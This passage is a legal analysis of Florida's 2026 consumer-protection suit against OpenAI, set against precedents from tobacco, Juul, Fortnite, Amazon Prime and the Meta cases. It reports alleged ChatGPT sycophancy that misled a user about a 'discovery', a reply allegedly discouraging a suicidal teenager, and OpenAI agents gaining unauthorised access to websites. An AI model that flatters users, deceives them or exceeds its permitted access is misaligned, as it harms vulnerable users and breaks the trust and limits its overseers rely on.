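The *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed on June 1 against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman is the fullest attempt so far to apply these ideas to a chatbot. The first four of its ten counts rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the other six allege negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance.

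In Count I, Florida lists what it considers unfair about ChatGPT:

- OpenAI does not warn of its dangers.
- It offers content unsuitable for children without adequate age checks, or without any.
- Children can easily use it without a parent's consent.
- It makes harmful information readily available, such as tips on self-harm, eating disorders and mass murder.
- It has features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use".
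- OpenAI did not test it adequately for safety.
- It promotes self-harm while OpenAI falsely presents it as safe.
- It is unreliable while OpenAI falsely presents it as reliable.
- It falsely presents itself as having human emotions.

Still within Count I, Florida repeats the list almost word for word, this time describing the practices as immoral and offensive to public policy. In Count II it uses the list again, with slightly different wording, for practices it calls unconscionable. The items on harmful information and compulsive use, which cover everyone in Count I and give children as an example, cover only children in Count II.

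The last three items on the list depend on false statements, so they are deception claims under another heading. Florida discusses sycophancy and memory at length in its account of the facts but does not name them on the list. They presumably belong under compulsive use, though Florida does not say which features it means. That will matter when the court weighs benefits, because it cannot weigh the benefits of a feature the state has not identified.

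Florida pleads both tests of unfairness. For the older one, it cites a 2003 Florida Supreme Court decision that sets a stricter test than Illinois does. The practice must offend established public policy and must also be immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious. For the modern test, Florida cites a 2014 appeals court decision about Porsche headlights that were easy to steal. The court refused to let the owners sue as a class, partly because those who already knew about the thefts might have been able to avoid the loss. An attorney general doesn't have to qualify as a class representative, but OpenAI can still use the court's reasoning against Florida, since many of ChatGPT's faults have been in the news for years.

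Count II looks weaker than Count I. To show procedural unconscionability, Florida argues that OpenAI offers its terms of use on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, that the terms give people no reasonable chance to understand how the product works, and that children cannot realistically bargain. Much of that is true of nearly every app. To show substantive unconscionability, Florida says that OpenAI misleads people about safety and has not built adequate safeguards. These are complaints about the product and its marketing, but the test Florida quotes concerns contract terms that unreasonably favour one party, and Count II does not identify any such term. Florida might have done better to attack the default setting that lets OpenAI train its models on users' conversations, which is at least part of the bargain.

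In Count III, Florida alleges deception, making much the same charges that other states brought in October. It treats even ChatGPT's first-person pronouns as part of a false claim to be human-like, and it accuses OpenAI of failing to disclose risks to children such as addiction and cognitive decline.

In Count IV, a predicate claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13. Under Florida's statute, violating certain other laws against unfair or deceptive practices also violates the statute itself. If the state proves the COPPA violation, it should not need to show separately that the practice was immoral or that its harms exceeded its benefits, although it pleads the three-part test in this count too, perhaps as a fallback. But COPPA applies to a general service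 like ChatGPT only if the operator actually knows it is collecting a child's data. Florida alleges that knowledge "on information and belief", meaning it does not yet claim to have direct proof.

### The fight over the court, and the motion to halt new models

OpenAI also used Count IV to move the case from state to federal court on July 2. It argued that a claim built on a federal statute belonged there and that applying COPPA to AI services was a novel question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida called the move "preposterous" because it had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) confirms that the state cited COPPA only as part of a claim under Florida law.

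Florida won this argument in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the judge found no federal jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on a violation of federal law. The judge also held that complete preemption, a rare doctrine that turns certain state claims into federal ones, did not apply. If other judges agree, a state can base a consumer-protection claim on a federal rule and still have its own courts hear it. The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT is unfair.

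On September 28 Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The injunction would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The motion relies heavily on incidents involving OpenAI's autonomous agents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) mentions the Hugging Face break-in, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian health department site.

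Courts generally grant a temporary injunction only when the plaintiff is likely to win and waiting for a trial would cause harm that money cannot repair. The request about minors follows naturally from the June complaint. The request about new models is harder to connect with it, because an agent breaking into a foreign website is a very different problem from a chatbot flattering a teenager. Florida could link them through its allegation of inadequate safety testing, but it would still have to show that the incidents injured consumers or were likely to. Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far have no known real-world harm.

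OpenAI responded by calling for industry-wide policies, as it later did when the October suits were filed. In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's online timeline of the case, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), still listed the motion as under deliberation.

### Is the injury substantial?

In its 1980 statement, the FTC ruled out trivial and speculative harms and said that emotional distress alone would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. But it said an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people" or creates a significant risk of concrete harm. A state can therefore rely on a few deaths or on a slight loss to millions of people, and Florida relies on both.

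Deaths are clearly a serious enough injury, since rare burns from tractor fuel were enough in the International Harvester case. The dispute about a chatbot would be over causation. The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year, so if 100 million Americans with the same average risk use a chatbot, roughly 14,000 of them will die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot has no effect. Some of them will have discussed suicide with it, so a list of such deaths, however long, doesn't establish that the chatbot increased the number.

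Florida can reasonably answer by pointing to the conversations themselves. It quotes messages in which ChatGPT allegedly discouraged Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died in 2025, from leaving a sign that his family might have seen. Those messages are much better evidence than his use of the product alone. The strongest evidence would probably be a comparison showing that one version of the model gave dangerous replies far more often than another to similar people, and OpenAI is more likely than anyone else to have such a comparison.

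Many of the incidents Florida describes happened elsewhere, including in California, Texas and Canada. They can help show how ChatGPT behaves, but Florida is suing to protect its own consumers. In its best-known local case, the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT about his weapon and about when the student union was busiest, but the victims may never have used ChatGPT.

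Unfairness law can cover people who were never the company's customers. Neovi ran a website that let people print cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters misused the site, but in 2010 a federal appeals court held that Neovi had also caused the losses. OpenAI would say that its case is different because ChatGPT gave the gunman only information. In private suits over the same shooting, it has argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of facts and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The argument about criminal use could hurt both Florida's product-liability counts and its unfairness count. The argument that ChatGPT is not a product threatens the product-liability counts much more than the unfairness count, which also covers services.

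Florida's evidence of small, widespread injuries is uneven. To support its claim that ChatGPT causes cognitive decline, Florida cites an MIT study in which 54 people wrote essays and those who used ChatGPT showed weaker brain connectivity. One would expect weaker connectivity when a machine does part of the work, and the result does not show lasting decline. Florida also cites a study in which people who used AI to diagnose themselves did no better than people who tried on their own. This undercuts advertising that presents ChatGPT as a capable health adviser. But if people do just as badly without ChatGPT, the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT injured them.

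Financial losses would be easier to measure than compulsive use. Florida recounts how ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian, over several weeks that he had made a historic mathematical discovery. He bought a subscription after it told him he needed one to develop the theory. If flattery similarly led a million people to spend $20 each on a subscription, the loss would be $20 million, which a court would readily call substantial. Compulsive use may be a more important injury, but proving it depends on contested evidence about what keeps people chatting.

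### Can adults avoid it?

The law generally expects adults to look after themselves when they can. Anyone who dislikes ChatGPT's manner can close it or try a competitor, which is a good answer to a complaint about an irritating feature that everyone can see, but a much weaker one when users can't detect the trait. A person who gets praise for a bad business plan does not see the reply a less flattering model would have given, and so may have no reason to leave.

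According to Florida, Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the theory was real, and it assured him that it was not role-playing. This helps the state because asking was a reasonable precaution, and ChatGPT's answers made it useless. OpenAI could respond that Brooks was able to avoid further injury by getting a second opinion. The New York Times reported that he stopped believing the theory after he described it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly wrong. But he took weeks to get that second opinion, and it seems harsh to expect every user to check one chatbot against another.

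Florida says people cannot avoid these harms because OpenAI makes no effort to tell them. That is overstated, since the state elsewhere quotes OpenAI's public admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". And if ignorance is the problem, OpenAI could fix it with a prominent warning, without changing the model. To justify requiring a design change, a state would need to show that warnings don't work well enough, perhaps by testing whether users who have read one still believe the flattery.

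Settings raise a similar issue. Florida notes that OpenAI turned memory on by default. An adult who knows about the setting can turn memory off, so the harm is avoidable, at least in theory. But a court should ask how many people know about the setting and understand why they might want to change it. Usage records could provide much of that information. Bystanders such as the shooting victims cannot avoid the harm by changing a setting.

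### The whole product or the feature?

The last part of the modern test is whether benefits outweigh the injury, and the result may depend on which benefits the court counts. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT to write, study, program and get answers to questions they would be embarrassed to ask a person. Florida will probably lose if the court weighs all of those benefits against the injuries in its complaint, but it has a much better chance if the court counts only the benefits of one feature, such as ending replies with an invitation to keep talking.

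Suppose a chatbot gives its users $1 billion in benefits a year, and its invitations to keep talking account for $10 million of those benefits but cause $50 million in harm. The product as a whole is plainly worth having, but users would be $40 million better off without the invitations. A court that looked only at the whole product would let the company keep any harmful feature, as long as the benefits of the rest of the product outweighed the harm.

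The wording of the test favours weighing the benefits of the challenged feature, not those of the whole product. In the Porsche decision that Florida quotes, the relevant benefits are those that the challenged practice produces. The FTC took the same approach in International Harvester, where it weighed the failure to warn drivers rather than the usefulness of tractors to farmers.

Florida claims in several places that the dangers outweigh any benefit of using ChatGPT, and its product-liability count extends this to "any benefits of having an available AI chatbot". That claim is very hard to prove, and the state doesn't need it. Florida makes a far more promising argument elsewhere, when it calls ChatGPT's human manner an "unnecessary feature" and argues that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features "while still producing a generative AI chatbot".

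One difficulty is that the features of a trained model are not separate parts like brakes. The training that makes a chatbot agreeable also helps it follow instructions. A warm tone may encourage one lonely person to depend on the chatbot and another to admit for the first time that they need help. A stricter model might refuse more dangerous requests but also turn away a nurse with a legitimate question about overdoses. The fair comparison is between the chatbot as sold and the best version the company could realistically have offered without the feature, taking into account anything useful that would have been lost with it.

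Sometimes the company has already made that comparison. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, ChatGPT kept working with the earlier version, so it is hard to argue that the product's value depended on the change. But the state should have to define the practice as something the company decided to do and could have done differently. If it calls the practice "encouraging suicidal teenagers", there are no benefits to discuss, and no one at OpenAI chose such a feature.

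By that measure, the allegation about testing may be the complaint's best unfairness claim. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day, replaced months of safety testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Users could not have known any of this. The main benefit to them was getting the model somewhat sooner, which is easier to weigh than the value of ChatGPT. Florida would still have to show that longer testing would probably have caught the behaviour that hurt people, and that OpenAI would then have fixed it.

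### Rules written after the fact

The main objection to applying these standards to chatbot design is that it lets a prosecutor write design rules after the product is on sale. In 2024, no Florida statute specified how agreeable a chatbot could be or how many weeks of testing it needed. If a court decides in 2027 that OpenAI's chatbot was too agreeable and tested too briefly, the company may owe penalties for breaking a rule it could not have looked up. Most states also elect their attorneys general, and a power to punish "immoral" design could tempt them to pursue whatever their voters dislike. A company that sells one chatbot nationwide might have to satisfy the strictest attorney general.

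A federal appeals court answered a similar objection in 2015. Hackers had broken into the Wyndham hotel company's computers three times, and the FTC called its security unfair. Wyndham complained that the agency had never said what security it required. The court held that the statute gave enough notice, because a company can compare the likely harm to its customers with the cost of preventing it, and after the second break-in Wyndham should have had a fair idea how that comparison would come out. Negligence law works in roughly the same way. Florida's statute adds a little protection by reserving civil penalties for wilful violations, but it counts a violation as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair.

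This reply is convincing for only some of Florida's allegations. A company whose own safety staff ask for more time before a launch has been warned, much as Wyndham was. But a company deciding in 2024 whether its chatbot should say "I" had no comparable warning, and people still disagree about whether it should. The objection is also stronger against the older test, because a company can estimate injuries and benefits in advance but can only guess what a judge will find oppressive.

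Courts can limit the damage by insisting on precise orders. In 2018 another federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to make ChatGPT "less addictive" would have the same defect. Count IV of Florida's case is the least open to the objection, because the FTC published its rules on children's data in 1999, sixteen years before OpenAI was founded.

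## Precedents from cigarettes, games, subscriptions and social media

Before chatbots, states and the FTC used the same or similar laws in cases over cigarettes, vaping devices, a video game, a shopping subscription and social media. The two most important of these cases for the suits against OpenAI ended in August 2026 and left Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, owing $942 million to New Mexico and up to $17.1 billion to 47 other states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

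### Cigarettes and vaping

In the 1990s states sued the tobacco companies, mainly to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. Many states also alleged that the companies had deceived the public about addiction and marketed cigarettes to children. In November 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest manufacturers, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using cartoon characters in advertisements, take down billboards and release internal documents.

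The tobacco settlement did not require manufacturers to change the cigarette. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) points out that the settlement tied payments to future sales, so manufacturers raised prices, and that a cigarette sold in 2026 is nearly identical to one from 1995. OpenAI sells subscriptions, so it could also respond to a purely financial settlement by raising prices. A state that wants a different chatbot has to negotiate for design changes as well as money. The tobacco cases are otherwise a poor guide, because cigarettes harm people who use them as intended and have no benefit comparable to help with writing or study.

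The cases against the e-cigarette maker Juul focused more on the product itself. Minnesota's 2019 suit attacked Juul's sleek devices, flavours and youth-oriented marketing. It alleged violations of consumer-protection law, a breach of the duty of reasonable care and a public nuisance, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). Juul and Altria, a tobacco company that had bought a large stake in Juul, settled for $60.5 million during a 2023 trial. Juul's settlements with the states totalled more than $1 billion and mostly restricted how it could market and sell its products.

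The cases against Juul give states a model for arguing that a company designed a product to appeal to minors. But minors could not lawfully buy e-cigarettes, whereas OpenAI's terms allow thirteen-year-olds to use ChatGPT. Nicotine is also a drug whose addictiveness scientists have measured for decades, while it is still disputed whether people become addicted to chatbots.

### Fortnite and Amazon Prime

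Two FTC cases concern the design of screens and settings. In December 2022 Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million, including $245 million for refunds. The FTC alleged that a confusing button layout led players to buy things by accident, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode, and that children could run up charges without a parent's consent.

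The other $275 million was a penalty under COPPA, the federal law on children's data. In that part of the case, the FTC also alleged that Epic acted unfairly by leaving live voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers, because the game matched them with strangers who sometimes bullied or harassed them. Epic had to switch chat off by default for these players.

The claim about default settings is more useful for a chatbot case. The FTC treated a setting as an unfair practice even though users could change it, and Florida could argue the same about ChatGPT's memory. However, the danger in Fortnite came from other players, so a state would have to explain what injury memory itself causes.

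In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership, alleging that Amazon enrolled shoppers who had not clearly agreed to join and deliberately made cancelling difficult. The cancellation process had four pages and fifteen options, and Amazon staff called it "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. The FTC sued under Section 5 and a 2010 federal law on online subscriptions. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had violated the 2010 law by collecting billing details before it disclosed the terms. Amazon settled the following week for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds.

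The same rules apply to a ChatGPT subscription, so a state would have a fairly ordinary case if OpenAI hid the price or the cancel button. The rules are much less help to a free user who finds it hard to stop chatting.

### New Mexico v. Meta: the jury's verdict

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. The case is a better test of the states' theories than the settlements because a jury and then a judge heard the evidence and decided.

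The state sued under its Unfair Practices Act and for public nuisance. Despite its name, the act defines an unfair or deceptive practice largely as a false or misleading statement that a seller knowingly makes. It separately forbids unconscionable practices, such as taking advantage of a person's inexperience to a grossly unfair degree. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) lists the main allegations:

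- Meta called its platforms safe for children despite warnings from its own employees and outside experts.
- Its algorithms steered minors towards sexual material and predatory adults.
- It had no effective way of checking users' ages.
- It built features to maximise engagement, which foreseeably harmed children's mental health.

The jury trial lasted from February 2 to March 24, 2026, and dealt only with the Unfair Practices Act. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the evidence centred on whether Meta's statements and omissions misrepresented its platforms and their risks. Judge Bryan Biedscheid excluded most evidence about harm to the state as a whole to avoid confusing the jurors, so they did not have to decide whether Instagram had caused a mental-health crisis.

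The jury in New Mexico's case against Meta reached a verdict in less than a day, according to *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026). It found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The state had asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children in New Mexico*. The judge had told jurors to count the minors who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, so the size of the penalty depended on what Meta failed to disclose. A state could win a similar penalty from a chatbot company without a ruling that any particular feature was unlawful.

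Much of the evidence came from Meta's own files. In an internal test in June 2019, the company found that teenagers made up 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers". In October 2020 an employee wrote that a feature called People You May Know was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. A presentation from May 2020 described teenagers as "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward because the parts of their brains that govern judgement and foresight were still maturing. It also contained a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions, which in turn led to less time spent.

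These documents were damaging because they showed that Meta's staff understood the link between particular features and effects the company had observed or expected. Some are less conclusive than they sound. In 2022 the company's researchers reported that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram in a given week showed behaviour "associated with problematic use", which is a much weaker finding than a diagnosis of addiction.

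Meta published regular reports on how much of the content on its platforms broke its rules. Biedscheid found that these reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users. Users had to open a menu, choose "help" and find another button to reach the reports in the app. The reports also measured how well Meta detected violations rather than how often teenagers encountered harm. OpenAI's August 2025 post about its safeguards is just as easy to miss, though it is more direct about the risk.

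### New Mexico v. Meta: the public nuisance order

Biedscheid heard the second part of the case without a jury in May 2026. On August 6 he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, this time for public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone, such as the use of a public beach. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the person responsible to stop the nuisance and clean it up. In *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, Zweifel-Keegan calls the theory of liability the first of its kind.

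Meta's lawyers had compared its platforms to a polluting factory, arguing that a court could make the owner stop the emissions but could not close the factory or interfere with what it made. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. He described the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution. He found that these harms had spread into schools, hospitals and police work. He also treated the 75,000 violations the jury found as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable, which is the main link between the consumer-protection verdict and the second award.

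On causation, he accepted calculations by Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, who had analysed a 2023 survey of young people in the state. Ward concluded that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental-health concern that they would not have had without social media. That was 21% of the children who had any such concern. (Taken together, the two figures imply that nearly half of the age group had at least one, so the category must have been broad.)

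Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey, but a survey taken at a single time can't easily show whether social media made teenagers depressed or whether depressed teenagers spent more time on it. Meta's experts said the research did not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid thought they had looked at the evidence too narrowly. He also had testimony from a psychiatrist who treats children, and from a psychologist who described experiments in which people who cut back on social media became less lonely and less depressed.

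Ward's figures covered social media as a whole, and American teenagers are more likely to use YouTube or TikTok every day than Instagram. The judge held that this did not excuse Meta, because its platforms only had to be a substantial cause of the nuisance. But he reduced the payment to reflect Meta's share of the market, according to *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026), from the marketing news site PPC Land.

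Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a fifteen-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer one would pay for harms that did not yet exist. He found no earlier New Mexico case in which a court had set up such a fund, so he relied on decisions from elsewhere, including a California case about lead paint. Meta could challenge this on appeal. It said in August that it would appeal, and it had no deadline for making the changes to its platforms, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

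One of those changes requires Meta to stop users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots, and to stop adults from prompting the chatbots to simulate such exchanges with a minor. Meta had expressed surprise that people were not using the chatbots as intended. The judge was unsympathetic because the company had spent much of the trial arguing that teenagers get around its safety tools.

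Biedscheid refused some of the state's largest requests. He would not order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, and called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational". He also declined to order the removal of infinite scroll and autoplay, although he agreed that they contribute to problematic use. He reasoned that the whole industry has these features, and that removing them from Meta alone could do too much harm to its ability to compete. Such an order might also conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230. He thought legislatures and agencies should deal with such features, which gives some support to OpenAI's call for industry-wide policies.

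KANW (2026) reported that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online. His department wants the legislature to require age verification and overhaul the state's consumer-protection laws.

Public nuisance may be harder to prove against a chatbot company. Biedscheid quoted a legal treatise under which pollution is not a public nuisance merely because it deprives a hundred riverside landowners of water, but becomes one if it closes a public beach. A chatbot that harms many people in separate private conversations is somewhat like the pollution that harms only the landowners. The state would need to show wider effects, such as those on schools and emergency rooms.

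However, Biedscheid relied on a 1940 New Mexico decision that an unqualified person who practises medicine can be a public nuisance because they endanger the whole community's health. That reasoning could apply naturally to a chatbot that claims to be a doctor and advises thousands of people.

### The multistate settlement with Meta

The larger case began in October 2023, when a coalition of states sued Meta in federal court and other states sued in their own courts. The states alleged that Meta designed features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 in violation of COPPA. California also relied on its laws against unfair competition and false advertising (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). A trial of claims by California,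 Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey was in its second week when the parties settled (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*, 2026).

Forty-seven states joined the settlement, along with the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not, though Texas made a separate agreement. The attorneys general announced the multistate deal, which needed court approval, on August 26, 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

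The Minnesota Attorney General puts the payments at between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. Meta's own figure is about $18 billion, which apparently includes Texas, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a think-tank report, also gives a total of about $18 billion for the two agreements. Fortune (2026) reported that state attorneys general describe the multistate deal as the largest state consumer-protection settlement outside tobacco. About $459 million of it does not concern children but settles a separate dispute over Facebook users' data and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to a detailed reading of the agreement in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

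Meta owes about $5 billion of the total only if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all become subject to comparable limits on teenagers' daily and overnight use. They could agree to the limits with the states, come under a law that requires them, or adopt them voluntarily and pass an independent audit. A second condition is that any of the three companies with annual profits above $10 billion must owe the states at least as much as Meta's conditional payments. Meta's public appeal to its rivals names only TikTok and YouTube, perhaps because Snap earns far too little for the second condition to apply.

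This arrangement partly protects Meta from losing teenagers to apps with looser rules, and gives the states a strong financial reason to pursue those apps. States could offer OpenAI similar terms if it objects to being the only chatbot company with new restrictions.

The agreement and the New Mexico order have many design terms in common:

| | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
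| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram | Two hours a day across both by default; a parent can lift it |
| Overnight | Most notifications off, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Apps largely blocked, midnight to 6 a.m.; most notifications off, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| School hours | Most notifications off | Most notifications off |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent allows them | Hidden unless a parent allows them |
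| Personalised feed | No change | Teenagers can choose a chronological feed instead |
| Oversight | Meta reports to the court and the state twice a year | An independent auditor |

The settlement's default of two hours a day, or 60 hours in a 30-day month, is stricter than New Mexico's limit. But it has large exceptions, because time spent on messages or on videos of at least 22 minutes does not count. If all three rivals accept comparable terms, the limit falls to one hour a day on each app, and the overnight block lengthens to nine hours.

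Meta must also interrupt long sessions with pauses, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and meet numerical targets for recognising minors. Within a year, for example, a commercial age check may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults. The FTC's order against LabMD lacked instructions this precise. The Meta settlement also bars misleading claims about the company's safety features for teenagers. This is its most conventional consumer-protection term and the easiest to copy in a chatbot case.

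The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta can remove the harmful features and still make nearly all its money by selling young people's attention to advertisers. The objection is fair, since most teenagers will probably keep the personalised feed. But the time limits restrict how much attention Meta can sell, whereas the 1998 tobacco settlement set no comparable limit on smoking.

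The settlement did not decide whether Meta broke the law. Meta denied liability, and the agreement states that it sets no standard of care and no precedent for states outside it. A judge reviewing such a settlement mainly considers whether its terms are fair and lawful, not whether the plaintiffs would have won. In their joint motion, which the Oregon Department of Justice (2026) published, the parties described the terms as fair and reasonable after more than two years of negotiation.

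The case shows how valuable internal records can be. The privacy group EPIC says the states relied heavily on research and messages that Meta had to hand over in the litigation. The June 2026 subpoena to OpenAI covers records on similar subjects.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On March 25, 2026, a day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a combined $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Because she sued for negligence, she had to prove that the companies' carelessness had injured her, whereas New Mexico did not have to prove what had happened to any particular child.

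The Los Angeles verdict is therefore more relevant to the families suing OpenAI than to the states. It shows that jurors can accept that an app's design injured someone, but it was not reached under a UDAP law and led to no civil penalties. Suits by individuals and school districts against Meta continue because the multistate settlement does not cover them.

### From a feed to a chatbot

A state that uses the Meta cases against OpenAI is assuming that a chatbot resembles a social media feed in the ways that mattered there. One obvious difference is who writes the words. A feed mostly ranks posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes its own replies. This helps the states prove responsibility, since OpenAI can't blame another user for a reply that encourages self-harm. (It also matters under Section 230, which protects companies from some claims over other people's content.)

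But it makes the remedy harder. Biedscheid could order Meta to send fewer notifications without changing any posts. In his factory comparison, a chatbot's replies would be the product and the harmful ones would also be the pollution, so a court could not clean up the pollution without changing the product. Biedscheid was unwilling to require changes even to Meta's ranking algorithm, which only decides the order of posts.

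The Meta cases also depend on the premise that the company optimises for engagement. Meta's researchers wrote that ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on algorithms, testified that Meta's systems use behavioural data to predict what will engage people from moment to moment. Chatbot developers rely heavily on ratings of individual answers, and an answer can get a high rating because it solved the problem and let the user leave.

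The financial incentives differ too. An extra hour on Instagram gives Meta more ad space to sell at little cost, whereas an extra hour of conversation with a subscriber uses OpenAI's computing power and brings in no extra fee. Advertising in a chatbot narrows that difference, but evidence about Meta's incentives can't prove what OpenAI's incentives are.

The harms also happen differently. Time limits make sense for Instagram because much of the alleged injury comes from the time spent on it, through lost sleep and distraction in class. Going by OpenAI's figure for average use, a two-hour limit would not affect most teenagers on ChatGPT. It might cut short some of the very long conversations in which safeguards are weakest, but it would not stop a teenager from getting dangerous advice in the first five minutes.

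There is also less population-wide evidence about chatbots. New Mexico had more than a decade of health surveys, covering years when nearly all teenagers used social media. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and a researcher repeating Ward's analysis would have to separate its effects from those of social media, which many of the same teenagers use.

Biedscheid listed several benefits of social media, such as keeping in touch with friends and helping small businesses find customers. But people also use chatbots for work and study, often in the same conversation as something more personal. A student might ask ChatGPT to explain a chemistry problem at one in the morning and then start talking about a break-up. An overnight block would protect the student from the conversation about the break-up, but it would also prevent the student from getting help with chemistry.

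The settlement with Meta partly avoids this problem by exempting messages and long videos, which software can easily tell apart from the feed. A chatbot company would have to guess the purpose of each conversation, and would sometimes be wrong. Users would lose much less under terms aimed at one feature. OpenAI could switch off romantic role-play for minors, as New Mexico ordered Meta to do, or stop sending them notifications at night, without taking away homework help.

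The comparison with social media works best for deception claims. If OpenAI's files showed that staff warned that safeguards were failing teenagers while the company told parents that they worked, a state could present much the same case that New Mexico put to its jury. The differences between a feed and a chatbot would hardly matter, because the state would need to prove that OpenAI knew of a serious risk and misled people about it, not that chatbots are addictive.

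The Meta cases give states little law to cite. A New Mexico jury's verdict does not bind a judge in Iowa or Texas, and an appeals court may overturn the nuisance order. The multistate agreement excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots from its definition of a new social media rival. The extra payments and stricter limits therefore don't depend on whether ChatGPT adopts similar rules, and a teenager who has used up two hours on Instagram can still use ChatGPT.

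## Designing chatbots for engagement and retention

In the Meta cases, states could point to internal documents that linked particular features to the time teenagers spent on Instagram. Florida accuses OpenAI of building features into ChatGPT that encourage compulsive use. Florida's account of the facts points to ChatGPT's memory, flattery, human-like language and suggestions for further conversation, though its formal list of unfair practices does not name these features. The evidence is much better for some engagement features than for others.

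### Useful, pleasant and compulsive use

People may keep using a chatbot because it helps them, because they enjoy it, or because they find it hard to stop and later wish they had. Companies can't distinguish these reasons by usage time alone. One person might spend three hours fixing a program with ChatGPT, another might spend three hours writing a fantasy story with a Character.AI character, and a third might keep talking to a chatbot for three hours after trying to stop at one in the morning.

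A law against unfair practices hardly applies to the programmer or the storyteller, since neither was injured. It could apply to the third person's use, because lost sleep is a real harm and the failed attempt to stop suggests that it was hard to avoid. But regret alone isn't enough, as people also regret staying up with a good novel. The state would have to show that a feature the company chose caused much of the unwanted use.

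*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) documents compulsive chatbot use, drawing on Reddit posts by people who describe themselves as hooked on role-play, an artificial companion, or endless questions and answers. People who post about addiction are not typical users, so the posts can't show how common the problem is. A company could measure that by counting how often people say they are leaving and then stay, or by asking them the next day whether the time was well spent.

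### Memory, follow-up offers and notifications

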